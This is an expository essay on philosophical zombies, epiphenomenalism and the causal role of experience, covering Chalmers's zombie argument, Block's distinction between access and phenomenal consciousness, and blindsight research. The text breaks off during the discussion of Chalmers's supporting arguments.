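# Philosophical zombies, epiphenomenalism and the causal role of conscious experience

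## What the question is and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious human but has no experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives the example of a person who smells roasting coffee and says, "I love that smell." In the same kitchen, a duplicate identical down to the last molecule would breathe in the same vapour, its nerve cells would fire in the same order, and it would say the same words and appear just as pleased. But it would experience no smell and no pleasure. *Zombies* then asks whether the duplicate is lying, mistaken, or somehow saying something true.

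Philosophers disagree about whether zombies could exist and what would follow if they could, though hardly anyone believes that they do exist. If a being could do everything a person does without any experience, then experience seems to be an addition to the physical workings of the body, which raises the question of what it does. That question is separate from whether zombies are possible, and some philosophers who think they are possible still hold that experience moves our limbs.

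### Experience, physicalism and two kinds of possibility

"Consciousness" has several everyday senses, among them being awake and being able to report what one perceives. Here it means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives the examples of seeing a vivid green, feeling a sharp pain, feeling a deep regret and thinking that one is late. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the properties that make up what an experience is like, such as the character of the smell of coffee. Using the word doesn't commit anyone to a theory, and physicalists also talk about qualia, which they take to be physical.

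Physicalism, often called "materialism", is the view that fixing all the physical facts fixes all the facts, including those about experience. In Saul Kripke's illustration, God creates the whole physical universe. A physicalist has to say that God then has nothing more to do for people to have experiences, such as smelling coffee.

The technical term for this dependence is supervenience. Mental facts supervene on physical facts when no two situations could differ mentally without also differing physically. The picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels in the same way, since nobody can change the picture without changing a pixel. Let P be the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe, and let Q be any truth about experience, such as that someone is smelling coffee. Physicalism requires that "if P, then Q" be necessarily true. A zombie world is one where P is true but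 nobody has any experience, so Q is false. If such a world is possible, "if P, then Q" is not necessarily true, and physicalism is false.

A few philosophers dispute even this. Stephan Leuenberger suggested in 2008 that a physicalist could admit worlds where something nonphysical blocks the experience that the physical facts would otherwise produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this doesn't help anyone who thinks an experience is identical with a brain state, or made up of one. If the experience is the brain state, no world has the brain state without the experience.

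Something is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature permit it. It is metaphysically possible if it could have been so in the widest real sense, whatever the laws. A stone that falls upwards is nomologically impossible, but most philosophers would say it is metaphysically possible because the laws could have been different. On Kripke's account, water that is not H2O is metaphysically impossible, because water is H2O and no change in the laws would produce water made of anything else.

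Physicalists and dualists (who hold that experience is something nonphysical) can agree that zombies are nomologically impossible, meaning that the laws of nature forbid them. A dualist may well think that a law of nature links experience to the brain, so that anyone who builds a working human brain in our world also produces experience. The physicalist therefore has to make the stronger claim that zombies are metaphysically impossible.

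Conceivability, by contrast, concerns what we can know. In most of this debate, a situation is conceivable if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. This is a stricter standard than being able to picture it. A student can picture herself proving a false theorem, but the situation contains a contradiction even if she never finds it. The best-known argument against physicalism moves from the premise that zombies are conceivable to the conclusion that they are metaphysically possible, and philosophers have challenged both claims.

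### Three kinds of duplicate

The duplicate in the kitchen matched the coffee drinker molecule for molecule. Two beings can also match in much weaker ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from failing to distinguish these kinds of match.

A behavioural duplicate does and says what the original would in every circumstance, whatever is going on inside it. It might be a machine that looks up each response in an impossibly long stored list. If such a duplicate had no experience, that would refute behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Hardly any physicalist would be troubled by this.

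A functional duplicate also matches the original's internal organisation. Its internal states stand in the same causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another, but its parts may be made of any material, such as silicon. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role. On this view, pain is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes wincing, worry and the wish for it to stop. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes a strict version, due to David Lewis, on which the word "pain" is synonymous with a description that mentions inputs and outputs but contains no mental vocabulary. If pain is defined this way, anything with the right organisation has it. A functional duplicate without experience would therefore show that functionalism is false as an account of experience.

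A functional duplicate of a person that lacked conscious experience would be compatible with physicalism. A physicalist may hold that pain is a particular kind of biological process, and that a silicon system with the same functional organisation lacks pain because it lacks that process. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many physicalists accept that merely behavioural or functional duplicates of us might have no qualia.

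Only the physical duplicate rules out that reply, because it has the same biology, chemistry and any other physical properties a physicalist might appeal to. If it could lack experience, then the physical facts don't settle whether something has experience, and physicalism itself is in trouble. So is functionalism, because a physical duplicate has the same functional organisation as the original.

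| Duplicate | What it shares with the original | What its lack of experience would refute |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outward behaviour in every circumstance | Behaviourism |
| Functional | Behaviour and internal causal organisation | Behaviourism and functionalism |
| Physical (a zombie) | Every physical property | Behaviourism, functionalism and physicalism |

Writers use the word "zombie" in different ways. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) introduce the philosopher's zombie as someone behaviourally indistinguishable from us, though they are discussing creatures functionally equivalent to us. The claim that zombies are obviously possible is far easier to accept for a talking machine than for a molecular copy, so it matters which kind of duplicate an author means.

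Being physically like us does not by itself guarantee that zombies behave exactly as we do, though people usually speak as if it did. Seager, in *Are Zombies Logically Possible?*, observes that a lack of consciousness implies nothing directly about how a zombie will move. Sameness of behaviour requires further assumptions, above all causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Without closure, a body that started out exactly like ours might behave differently because it lacked a cause that experience normally supplies.

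### From Descartes's machines to Chalmers

René Descartes expected exactly that. He held that animals are automata and that much of what the human body does is mechanical too. The *Traité de l'Homme* asks the reader to suppose that digestion, memory, the passions and the movements of the limbs follow from the arrangement of the organs, much as a clock's movements follow from its weights and wheels. But he thought that a mechanical imitation of a person could be detected, because it could not use language creatively or act suitably in every kind of situation. A human body without its mind might breathe, walk or even sing, but it would not pass for a person, so Descartes did not have to consider the possibility of zombies.

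The Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet came much closer in the eighteenth century. He wrote that God could surely make an automaton that imitated all the actions of a man, including internal ones such as the movements that give rise to ideas. Its words would represent judgments and reasoning. Adding a soul that watches the automaton's movements and believes it causes them would produce a human being. The automaton without that soul is very nearly a zombie.

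T. H. Huxley brought Bonnet's passage some of its later readers by quoting it at length. By Huxley's time many scientists thought that physics could explain every physical event that has an explanation at all, and physiologists had begun to extend such explanations to behaviour. Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) drew on experiments with frogs and on a French doctor's report of a brain-injured man who fell into abnormal states. In one of these states the man was writing a letter on a stack of ten sheets. When somebody removed the top sheet after a line or two, he carried on writing on the next as if nothing had happened. This continued until he signed the fifth sheet, which was otherwise blank. He then appeared to reread the page, and wrote in corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man either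 conscious or unconscious.

Huxley concluded that consciousness in animals is a by-product of the brain's activity, with no more influence on it than a steam-whistle has on a locomotive's engine. He thought the same was true of people. "We are conscious automata," he wrote, and he held that the feeling of willing an act is a symbol of the brain state that causes the act. This is epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. In *Are We Automata?*, James (1879) described the theory, which he rejected, by comparing consciousness to a shadow that accompanies a traveller without affecting his steps.

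Huxley accepted that consciousness exists and denied only that it has any influence. But if it has none, its absence would make no observable difference. In 1931 the British philosopher G. F. Stout argued that if epiphenomenalism is true, it should be quite credible that the world would have run just as it has if no one had ever had an experience. Human bodies would still have built bridges, written books, made speeches in Parliament and argued about materialism. Stout objected that this is incredible to common sense. Broad (1931), reviewing Stout's *Mind and Matter*, notes that "materialism" was Stout's name for epiphenomenalism. Most philosophers now class epiphenomenalism as a form of dualism.

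Stout had treated a world without experience as too absurd to accept, but forty years later, in the 1970s, philosophers treated beings without experience as possible and used them to argue against the view that mental states are brain states. Keith Campbell's *Body and Mind* (1970) described an "imitation man" whose brain states match ours in their physical and chemical properties, but who feels no pain and sees no colours. Reviewing the book, Williams called the existence of imitation men self-contradictory. Williams took from P. F. Strawson the view that observable facts about behaviour supply logically adequate criteria for saying that someone is in pain. On that view, a being that meets all the criteria cannot be a mere imitation.

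In two 1974 papers, Robert Kirk named these beings "zombies" and used them to argue against physicalism in general. The name comes from Caribbean folklore, where, as Kirk explains in *Zapping the Zombies*, zombies are corpses that magicians cause to walk about and work. Unlike the philosophical kind, they would not pass for normal people. Part of Kirk's contribution was to state that physicalists are committed to the physical truths entailing the mental ones, so that a single possible zombie would refute physicalism. His arguments that zombies are possible were weaker, because they relied on much the same intuitions as the original idea. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Zombies and Consciousness* quotes his later recollection of the "excited state" in which behaviourism, functionalism and the leading materialist theories all seemed to melt away. He now argues that zombies are not even conceivable.

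The papers drew little notice until David Chalmers built a systematic case against physicalism around zombies in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Most of the current literature is a response to that book.

### Six positions

Chalmers later sorted the main views of consciousness into six types, lettered A to F. The first three are materialist. According to the other three, experience, or something that underlies it, is a basic feature of the world. Chalmers says he thinks types A, B and C are mistaken and gives some credence to each of the others, but the sorting is also useful to people who lean towards materialism. In the table, "possible" means metaphysically possible.

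| Position | Are zombies conceivable? | Are zombies possible? | Does experience have physical effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A materialism | No, at least on reflection | No | Yes, as a physical or functional process |
| Type B materialism | Yes | No | Yes, as a physical or functional state |
| Type C materialism | For us now, but not for an ideal reasoner | No | Yes, as a physical process |
| Type D dualism (interactionism) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a nonphysical cause |
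| Type E dualism (epiphenomenalism) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type F monism (Russellian monism) | Depends on what counts as physical | Depends on what counts as physical | Yes, as the intrinsic nature of what physics describes |

Type-A materialists such as Daniel Dennett hold that once we have explained how the brain discriminates, reports and controls behaviour, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Some of them say that consciousness does not exist, and others that it exists and is a set of such abilities. Chalmers regards this difference as one of vocabulary. Type-B materialists accept that the facts about experience cannot be deduced from the physical facts, but still identify experience with something physical, as water is identified with H2O. Type-C materialists attribute the gap between the two kinds of fact to our present ignorance or our limited minds. Chalmers doubts that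 type C is stable, and argues that it becomes one of the other views once its holders say how the gap would close.

The materialist types have a "yes" in the last column because they take experience to be physical, and physical processes have physical effects. But a materialist still has to explain how an experience's mental character can contribute to its effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) warns that materialism has not ended worries about whether the mental has any effects.

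Type D is the family of views held by Descartes and, in the twentieth century, by Karl Popper and John Eccles, among others. Type-D dualists reject causal closure for our world, but they can allow a world with the same physical events in which some of those events lack the causes they have here. This explains the type-D row, which looks odd at first because, if experience helps to move the body, one would expect a body without experience to behave differently. Type-E dualists usually accept closure and, to keep it, deny that experience has effects. Chalmers lists Huxley and Campbell under type E.

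Type-F monism draws on Bertrand Russell's point that physics describes how things are related and what they are disposed to do, but not what they are in themselves (their intrinsic properties). Type-F monists hold that these intrinsic properties are experience, or simpler properties that together make up experience. Their view of zombies depends on what "physical" means. If a complete physical description includes the intrinsic properties, zombies may be inconceivable. If physical terms pick out those properties only by what they do, zombies are conceivable but not possible, because the world we imagine matches ours only in structure. If "physical" covers structure alone, zombies are both conceivable and possible. Chalmers thinks the choice among these is ultimately a matter of terminology.

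Some views fit none of the six well. Followers of W. V. Quine may reject the table's distinctions between the conceivable and the possible. Idealists hold that the physical world is made up of an observer's conscious states. A few dualists accept causal closure but still hold that experience has physical effects, for instance by saying that a pain and a brain state are each enough to make the hand pull back.

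## Having an experience and having information available for use

Some researchers have tried to find out what experience does by studying people who have lost part of it. If a patient is no longer conscious of something and also can't do something that other people can, perhaps consciousness normally makes that ability possible. The philosopher Ned Block thinks these arguments usually rely on an ambiguity in the word "consciousness". *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (Block, 1994) distinguishes two concepts that the word covers, phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. The paper was published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1995, and researchers still argue about the distinction.

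### Two concepts

Block uses "phenomenal consciousness" to mean experience, which he doubts anyone can define without circularity. He defines a state as access-conscious if, because someone is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He doesn't insist on speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains that being "poised" for a use means being disposed to it in a certain way. A state can therefore be access-conscious even when nobody is using the information, provided the information is ready for use.

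When a driver stops at a red light, she normally experiences the light as red and also has the information that it is red, which she can use to brake or to explain to a passenger why she braked.

Access is defined functionally, by what the rest of the system can do with a piece of information. A functional duplicate of the driver would have all of her access consciousness by definition, but whether it would have any experience is a further question. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, allows that the concepts of access and experience may still pick out the same thing in the brain, as "water" and "H2O" do.

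### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signal from the eyes, leaves people blind in the corresponding part of their visual field. Some of them can still say what is there if an experimenter makes them guess. This ability is called blindsight, and it is the most common source of arguments about what consciousness is for.

*Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes an experiment with GY, a patient who lost nearly all of this area on the left side after a road accident at the age of eight. A spot moved in one of two directions in his blind field. He used two keys to indicate which way it had moved, guessing if necessary, and two others to indicate whether he had had any experience of it, however slight. As the experimenters lowered the contrast between the spot and the background, he reported an experience on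 far fewer trials, but his judgments of direction stayed accurate. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience and still judged its direction well.

One early worry was that light might be leaking into the part of the visual field that still worked. Weiskrantz answers it with the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients couldn't detect a light that fell on the blind spot, which means none was leaking, but they reliably detected the same light when it fell on the blind field around the spot.

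Some patients can also act on what they say they can't see. In *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998), two people reached for objects in their blind fields and shaped their hands in advance to fit each object's size, shape and orientation, with accuracy well above chance. They did less well when they had to choose which of six letters had appeared, beating chance "but not dramatically".

Patients make these guesses because someone asks them to. The psychologist Tony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Block thinks this example is not quite realistic, because such patients probably can't make out shapes well enough to pick out a glass. Still, it illustrates the usual finding that patients don't act on the information unprompted.

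### What the missing ability shows

Marcel and several others drew a conclusion about consciousness from this. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
2. The patient does not use information about the glass to reason, to report or to begin an action, although some of that information is in the brain.
3. So one function of consciousness is to make information available for those uses.

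Owen Flanagan made this argument in 1992. He wrote that patients never start an action towards things in the blind field because they are not subjectively aware of them.

Block objects that "conscious" can mean two things in the first premise. If it means access-conscious, the conclusion is true but trivial, since it amounts to the claim that access to information makes the information accessible. If it means phenomenally conscious, the conclusion is interesting but doesn't follow, because the patient lacks access as well as experience, and the lack of access is enough to explain why the hand doesn't move. Crediting experience with this obvious function of access is therefore a mistake.

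Block leaves open whether experience has a function. Someone could propose that the patient lacks access *because* the experience is missing, and Block calls this a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy. If it is right, experience would have a function, perhaps as the gateway through which information reaches the systems that control reasoning and action. But access might instead produce experience, or some other process might produce both, and in those cases experience might be a by-product. If experience is a kind of information processing, it has whatever function that processing has. We can't determine from blindsight alone which of these is right.

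Block makes a similar complaint about John Searle's use of some cases described by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. Penfield's patients had epileptic seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano, and carried on mechanically. Searle took them to be totally unconscious and inferred that consciousness adds flexibility and creativity to what we do. But one of these patients threaded his way through a crowd, and Block asks whether he didn't see the people he avoided. Penfield's descriptions mostly concern failures of planning and decision, and give little reason to think that the patients had lost sensation. Block also notes that Searle says elsewhere that a driver totally unconscious of the road would crash, which is hard to reconcile with the epileptic who drives home.

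This style of argument also has a more general weakness, which would remain even if everyone used "conscious" in a single sense. Losing one part of a complicated system can cause failures that have nothing to do with what the part was for. Block illustrates this with Martians who want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for. They vaporise it, the pipes burst, everybody comes out to look, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

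### The superblindsighter

To separate access from experience, Block needs at least a possible case of one without the other. A functional duplicate with no experience would have access alone, but philosophers dispute whether there could be such a thing, so he describes something more modest. Imagine a blindsight patient who learns to prompt himself. Nobody asks him to guess. It simply comes to him that there is an X on his blind side, much as the solution to a problem can pop into one's head, and he can then reason about the X, mention it and act on it. He says that he just knows it is there, and that this is quite unlike seeing an X on his good side. This is the superblindsighter. Taking him at his word, the content of his perceptual state is access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. (His *thought* that there is an X may well be both.)

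Block calls the superblindsighter a very limited partial zombie. He deliberately limits the example by giving the superblindsighter worse access than a sighted person has. A functionalist can accept the case and say that experience is just very high-quality access, which the superblindsighter lacks. Block and the functionalist would seriously disagree only about someone whose blind side worked as well as the sighted side. Block thinks such a person is possible, and Dennett would call the description incoherent.

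Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, argues that none of Block's examples shows that either phenomenal consciousness or access consciousness can occur without the other, and that on some plausible readings the two terms refer to the same psychological phenomenon.

Nobody has found a superblindsighter. Block followed up several reports of patients and of a monkey who seemed to come close, but none held up. He thinks this is what the argument from blindsight gets right. In every known case of blindsight, experience and access seem to be missing together, which suggests some close connection between them. Experience might be the means by which access works, as water is the means by which a hydraulic computer runs. An electrical computer could do the same calculations without water, but that wouldn't show that the water in the hydraulic one does nothing.

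### Is blindsight unconscious?

All of this assumes that the patients are right when they say they experience nothing. Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that they have faint and abnormal conscious vision, and that they deny seeing anything because they set a very high standard for what counts as seeing.

A 1997 experiment illustrates this explanation. Robert Kentridge and colleagues flashed a black circle in GY's blind field during one of two 600-millisecond intervals and asked him which interval it was. He did very well while reporting no awareness. Suppose the circle produces a weak conscious signal. To answer "Did you see anything?", GY has to decide whether the signal is strong enough to count as seeing something, and a cautious person will keep saying no. To choose between the intervals, he only has to pick the one with the stronger signal,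 so his caution makes no difference. He could therefore choose correctly nearly every time while denying that he saw anything in either interval.

There is good evidence that GY is cautious in this way. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured his standard in 1998 and found it far stricter when he answered yes or no than when he chose between intervals. For moving stimuli, this difference explained the whole gap between his results on the two kinds of test. For stationary stimuli it did not, and GY seemed to pick up more when choosing between intervals. Many people took this to mean that forced guesses draw on unconscious information. Phillips prefers Azzopardi and Cowey's own later suggestion that GY's standard shifts from trial to trial, which would make him look less sensitive on yes-or-no questions than he is.

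Phillips treats another result in the same way. Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the place where a striped patch had *not* appeared. When a high-contrast patch appeared in his blind field, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to choose it (64%). Persaud and Cowey argued that if he had been conscious of the patch, he could have used that information to avoid choosing its location. Phillips replies that GY may have followed the natural rule of choosing the stronger signal, as before, unless he actually *saw* the patch. Since he would rarely count himself as seeing anything, this rule would produce the same errors. This is possible, but it requires GY to have a conscious signal that he fails to use when the task calls for it.

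Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that Phillips can explain some of the studies and that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli, but they doubt that he can explain the main findings taken together. In their view, awareness is sometimes clearly worse than one would expect from the patient's visual sensitivity, and this relative gap is enough to make blindsight important.

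More recent evidence suggests that at least some patients do under-report. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people with damage to the brain's visual pathways. Red targets appeared in their sighted and blind fields, and they were asked to press a key when they noticed one, however faintly. One man, P4, never pressed the key for targets in his blind field, but his pupils, blinks and small eye movements responded to them. The researchers therefore interviewed him and asked him instead to press the key whenever he saw a target or had any sensation in that area, whether or not he thought the target had caused it. His detection rate went from 0 to 0.54, with no false alarms. He described a feeling of movement, or something like a vibration, and was surprised to learn that it had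 anything to do with the targets.

Kronemer and colleagues also asked P4 which of two ways each target was turned. He got 34 of 54 right (63%, significantly above chance) and said that he was going by instinct. P4 had been having experiences that he didn't report, as we would expect on Phillips's account. But feeling movement is different from experiencing how a cross is turned, and nothing he said suggests that he experienced the orientation. His case is good evidence against treating "I saw nothing" as "I experienced nothing", and weaker evidence that experience guided his guesses. Another patient, P5, showed clear blink and eye-movement responses but hardly ever reported noticing anything. The researchers couldn't tell whether her brain was processing the targets unconsciously or she too had experiences she wasn't reporting.

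The outcome of this dispute matters less to the argument about function than one might expect. If blindsight is unconscious, experience and access are both missing, and we can't tell which absence explains the lost ability. If it is faintly conscious, the patient has some experience and still fails to use the information, so the lost ability can't simply be due to missing experience. Block says his diagnosis doesn't depend on which is true.

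The dispute does, however, raise a problem for another of Block's views, that people can have experiences to which they have no access. If they can, someone's failure to report an experience is poor evidence that they didn't have one, and failures to report are the main evidence that blindsight is unconscious. Phillips makes this objection in *Consciousness and Criterion* and says the problem is especially pressing for Block.

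### Nine letters and a tone

Block gives an everyday example of experience without access. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that someone outside has been using a pneumatic drill for some time. Block says that you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He acknowledges that he is relying on introspection. A critic can reply that the information was available for use all along, because you could have noticed the drill at any moment, or that you didn't experience the noise until you noticed it.

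He found a more precise example in an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed arrays of letters, for example three rows of three, for as little as 50 milliseconds. People typically said they had seen all or most of the letters, but they could name only about half. Sperling then played a tone immediately after the array disappeared. A high tone meant they should report the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. They could now usually name all three letters in whichever row the tone indicated, but usually no others after that.

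Since nobody knew which row the tone would pick out, information about all nine letters must still have been in the visual system when it sounded. Most people can't report all of it, presumably because it fades or because naming letters uses a limited capacity. None of this is controversial. Block also says that, as a subject, he experienced all or almost all of the letters at once, and as specific letters (or at least specific shapes), but didn't have access to all of them jointly. If he is right, people can experience more than they have access to, or as philosophers now say, experience "overflows" access.

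Much again depends on what "poised" means. Each letter was available in the sense that the subject could have named it if given the right tone. Only the whole set was unavailable, so critics can say that Sperling's subjects had access to everything they experienced, one row at a time. Block also admits that people have to name letters one after another, and that the result might be different if they could report them all at once.

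Others doubt that the subjects experienced all nine letters. The brain may have stored most of them unconsciously, and the tone may then have made one row conscious in time for the report. Or the subjects may have experienced only a few definite letters, along with a general impression that there were more. On this second account, people believe they saw every letter clearly because they find letters in whichever row they turn to. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and access*, argues that the data Block relies on can be interpreted without separating experience from accessibility. Sperling's numbers fit all of these accounts because he measured what people could report, not what they experienced before the tone.

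Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, offer a way to accept much of what the subjects say without accepting overflow. They treat phenomenal content and access as two conditions that every conscious state must meet. Content that nothing else in the brain has accessed is unconscious, even if it is in the right format for experience. People therefore can't experience more than they access, but they can experience more than they report, because reporting also takes memory and language. On this view, Sperling's subjects may be right that they had a rich experience. The view would also explain why nobody finds one of Block's two kinds of consciousness alone, but only by defining consciousness as requiring both. Someone who thinks the subjects experienced the nine letters without access will say that this definition begs the question.

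Block also cites evidence from dentistry. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised cabins sometimes felt pain that seemed to re-create earlier dental work, apparently because the changing air pressure stimulated their sinuses. To investigate, two American dentists put patients under general anaesthetic, numbed one side of the mouth with a local anaesthetic as well, and worked on both sides. When they later stimulated the lining of the nose, patients felt pain like that of the dental work only on the side that had not been numbed. Perhaps the patients had felt pain during the work, even though they could not reason or report anything at the time. Block concedes that there may have been no pain then, only memory traces like those pain would have left.

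### Could anyone detect an experience without access?

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued in 2011 that evidence of this kind could never settle the matter. They imagined a "perfect experiment" in which surgeons cut the connections between the brain areas that process colour and the areas responsible for attention, language and decision-making. The colour areas go on working as before. The patient looks at something red and says that he sees no colour. If activity in the colour areas is enough for experience, as some theories hold, he is experiencing red and doesn't know it. But nothing he says or does could support this, because the operation has cut off every route by which the experience could affect his behaviour. Cohen and Dennett concluded that theories which separate experience from function in this way can be neither confirmed nor refuted, and so lie outside science.

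This objection concerns what we could find out, and it doesn't show that there is no such experience. Block had already criticized psychologists who define experience by its effects on judgment and control because they want something measurable. Such a definition, he wrote, does no good "if the result is measuring something [else]." His side can add that scientists often infer things they can't observe. They might identify the brain processes that accompany experience in people who can report it, then look for the same processes in people who can't. But everyone who can report an experience also has access to it, so any process researchers find this way might accompany the access rather than the experience.

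The objection is also weaker against Sperling's letters than against the imagined surgery. Subjects could have reported any of the letters if they had heard the right tone, so the letters were never cut off from all access.

In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett compares consciousness to fame. Being famous consists in many people knowing about you, and isn't an extra property that causes them to know. He argues that, similarly, the availability of information throughout the brain is consciousness itself, rather than its cause, and that there is nothing further to detect.

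### Which of the two does the work?

Block mentions the psychologist Bernard Baars, who attributed eighteen functions to consciousness because losing it, through distraction or anaesthesia for example, inhibits or destroys them. Block's distinction suggests testing each claim by replacing the word "consciousness" with "access" and checking whether the evidence supports the new claim just as well. If it does, the evidence doesn't yet show that experience itself has that function.

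One claim is that consciousness lets us combine information from different senses to make a plan. People under anaesthesia can't do this, but they also have little or no access to the information, so we can't conclude from their failure that experience contributes anything. To show that experience itself contributes, we would want to compare cases in which access is the same but experience differs. A real superblindsighter would come closest to making that comparison possible.

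A claim can fail this test and still be true, because experience may be part of how human brains achieve access. Mudrik and colleagues hold that consciousness has functions, at the very least enabling reports, since every conscious state involves access. But they add that access may account for all of these functions, in which case a system could perform them without experience. Dennett would say that the test fails to distinguish experience from access, because experience does nothing beyond what access does. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he proposes asking instead what happens once some content has reached consciousness.

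## The zombie argument and whether zombies can be conceived

The argument against physicalism that Chalmers builds on zombies takes four lines:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a physicalist has to reject at least one of them. Kind notes in *Chalmers' Zombie Argument* (2011) that both premises have critics. Type-A materialists reject the first, and type-B materialists reject the second.

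The argument would work just as well with a less extreme case than a zombie. Physicalism would also be false if there could be a physical duplicate of you that lacked one of your experiences, or that experienced blue where you experience red. Anyone who hopes to reject the argument's first premise, that zombies are conceivable, therefore has to show that these cases are inconceivable too.

### Why the standard has to be strict

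Most people who hear about zombies can form some idea of one, and on a loose enough standard that makes zombies conceivable. Christopher Hill, for example, argued that reasoning alone doesn't connect pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres, because a person can fully master either concept without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this standard is too loose. A pupil can know what pi is (the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter) and what a rational number is (one whole number divided by another) without knowing that pi is not rational. By Hill's standard, a rational value for pi would be conceivable. If everything conceivable were possible, pi could have been rational, but mathematicians have proved that it couldn't.

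The looser the standard, the easier it is to accept that zombies are conceivable and the harder it is to accept that conceivable things are possible. This is why the argument uses the strict sense, in which something is conceivable only if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. A rational value for pi fails, because there is a proof against it. (Some arguably impossible things still pass. Reasoning alone can't tell anyone that water is H2O, and Chalmers uses a theory of meaning called two-dimensional semantics to deal with such cases. They bear on the step from conceivability to possibility.)

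Chalmers distinguishes three grades of this strict notion of conceivability, which Carruth (2016) sets out in *Powerful Qualities, Zombies and Inconceivability*. A situation may show no contradiction at first glance, after sustained scrutiny, or even to an ideal reasoner. The zombie argument needs the third. Since nobody is an ideal reasoner, the available evidence is that people have thought hard about zombies and found no contradiction. Chalmers takes this to be an excellent guide to what an ideal reasoner would find.

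Conceivability is not a perfect guide to possibility, because people can misdescribe what they imagine. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) gives the example of someone who claims to conceive that Fermat's last theorem is false, having imagined leading mathematicians announcing a counterexample. The imagined scene is coherent, but the theorem is still true in it and the mathematicians are mistaken. A critic of the zombie argument has to say that we similarly misdescribe what we imagine when we think we are conceiving of a zombie.

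### Five supports

Chalmers finds it obvious that zombies are conceivable and compares them with a mile-high unicycle. Nobody has built one, but the description makes sense, and anyone who claimed that it contained a contradiction would have to show where. He thinks critics of zombies have the same burden of proof. The comparison slightly overstates the case for zombies, because we understand unicycles completely and don't understand experience nearly as well. Chalmers doesn't rely on obviousness alone, and he offers five supporting arguments.

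The first is the zombie case itself, which Chalmers strengthens with Block's thought experiment, often called the homunculus-head. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a huge team of tiny people disables your brain and takes over its work. Each person does the job of one neuron, using a mobile phone to receive and pass on its signals. The rest of your body works normally, so it still walks around and says it likes the coffee. In Chalmers's version, the people of a large nation such as China do the same job by radio. They control an empty robot body, with sensors that send them information and motors that move its limbs.

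Many people find it incredible that such a system would have experiences of its own, over and above those of the people in it. Functionalists may reply that it would, and Chalmers suspects that they are right. His argument doesn't depend on the answer. It needs only the premise that the question is open, so that someone who denies that the system has experiences may be mistaken but isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if he called a bachelor married. The reasoning then goes:

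1. We can suppose without contradiction that the homunculus-head has no experience.
2. It differs from a zombie only in having little people where the zombie has neurons.
3. Putting neurons in place of the people, with the same organisation, would not introduce a contradiction.
4. So we can suppose without contradiction that a zombie has no experience.

The third step is plausible because the concept of a neuron does not include experience. Chalmers thinks the odd materials are useful because we don't habitually associate phones and radios with experience. We are so used to finding brains and experience together that we may mistake this regularity for a connection in meaning.

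To answer this argument, a functionalist must claim more than that the homunculus-head would be conscious. He must claim that denying it is incoherent. But "open question" can mean either that neither answer is contradictory or only that we have not found a contradiction. Whether Fermat's last theorem was true was an open question in the second sense for more than 350 years, though its falsehood was inconceivable in the strict sense all that time. We see no contradiction in supposing that the homunculus-head is not conscious, which is evidence, but not proof, that there is none.

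Chalmers next appeals to the inverted spectrum, in which a physical duplicate of you has the experience you call "blue" when he looks at blood but, like everyone around him, calls the blood "red". Some philosophers object that human colours aren't symmetrical enough to swap. Reds seem warm and blues cool, and we can tell apart more shades of red than of yellow, so an inverted person's experiences would fit his reactions badly. Chalmers replies that a bad fit is odd but not contradictory, and that we could instead consider creatures who see just two colours with no such differences between them. This case supports a weaker conclusion than the zombie case, because someone might accept that the physical facts leave open which experiences a person has and still hold that they guarantee he has some.

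Two of the supporting arguments concern knowledge. We believe in experience because each of us has it. Someone who knew every physical fact about the universe but had never had an experience would find that many organisms talk about their inner lives, and might reasonably conclude that it was just talk. No comparable doubt arises about whether other things are alive or how tall they are. Chalmers adds Frank Jackson's case of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but, having never seen red, doesn't know what seeing it is like.

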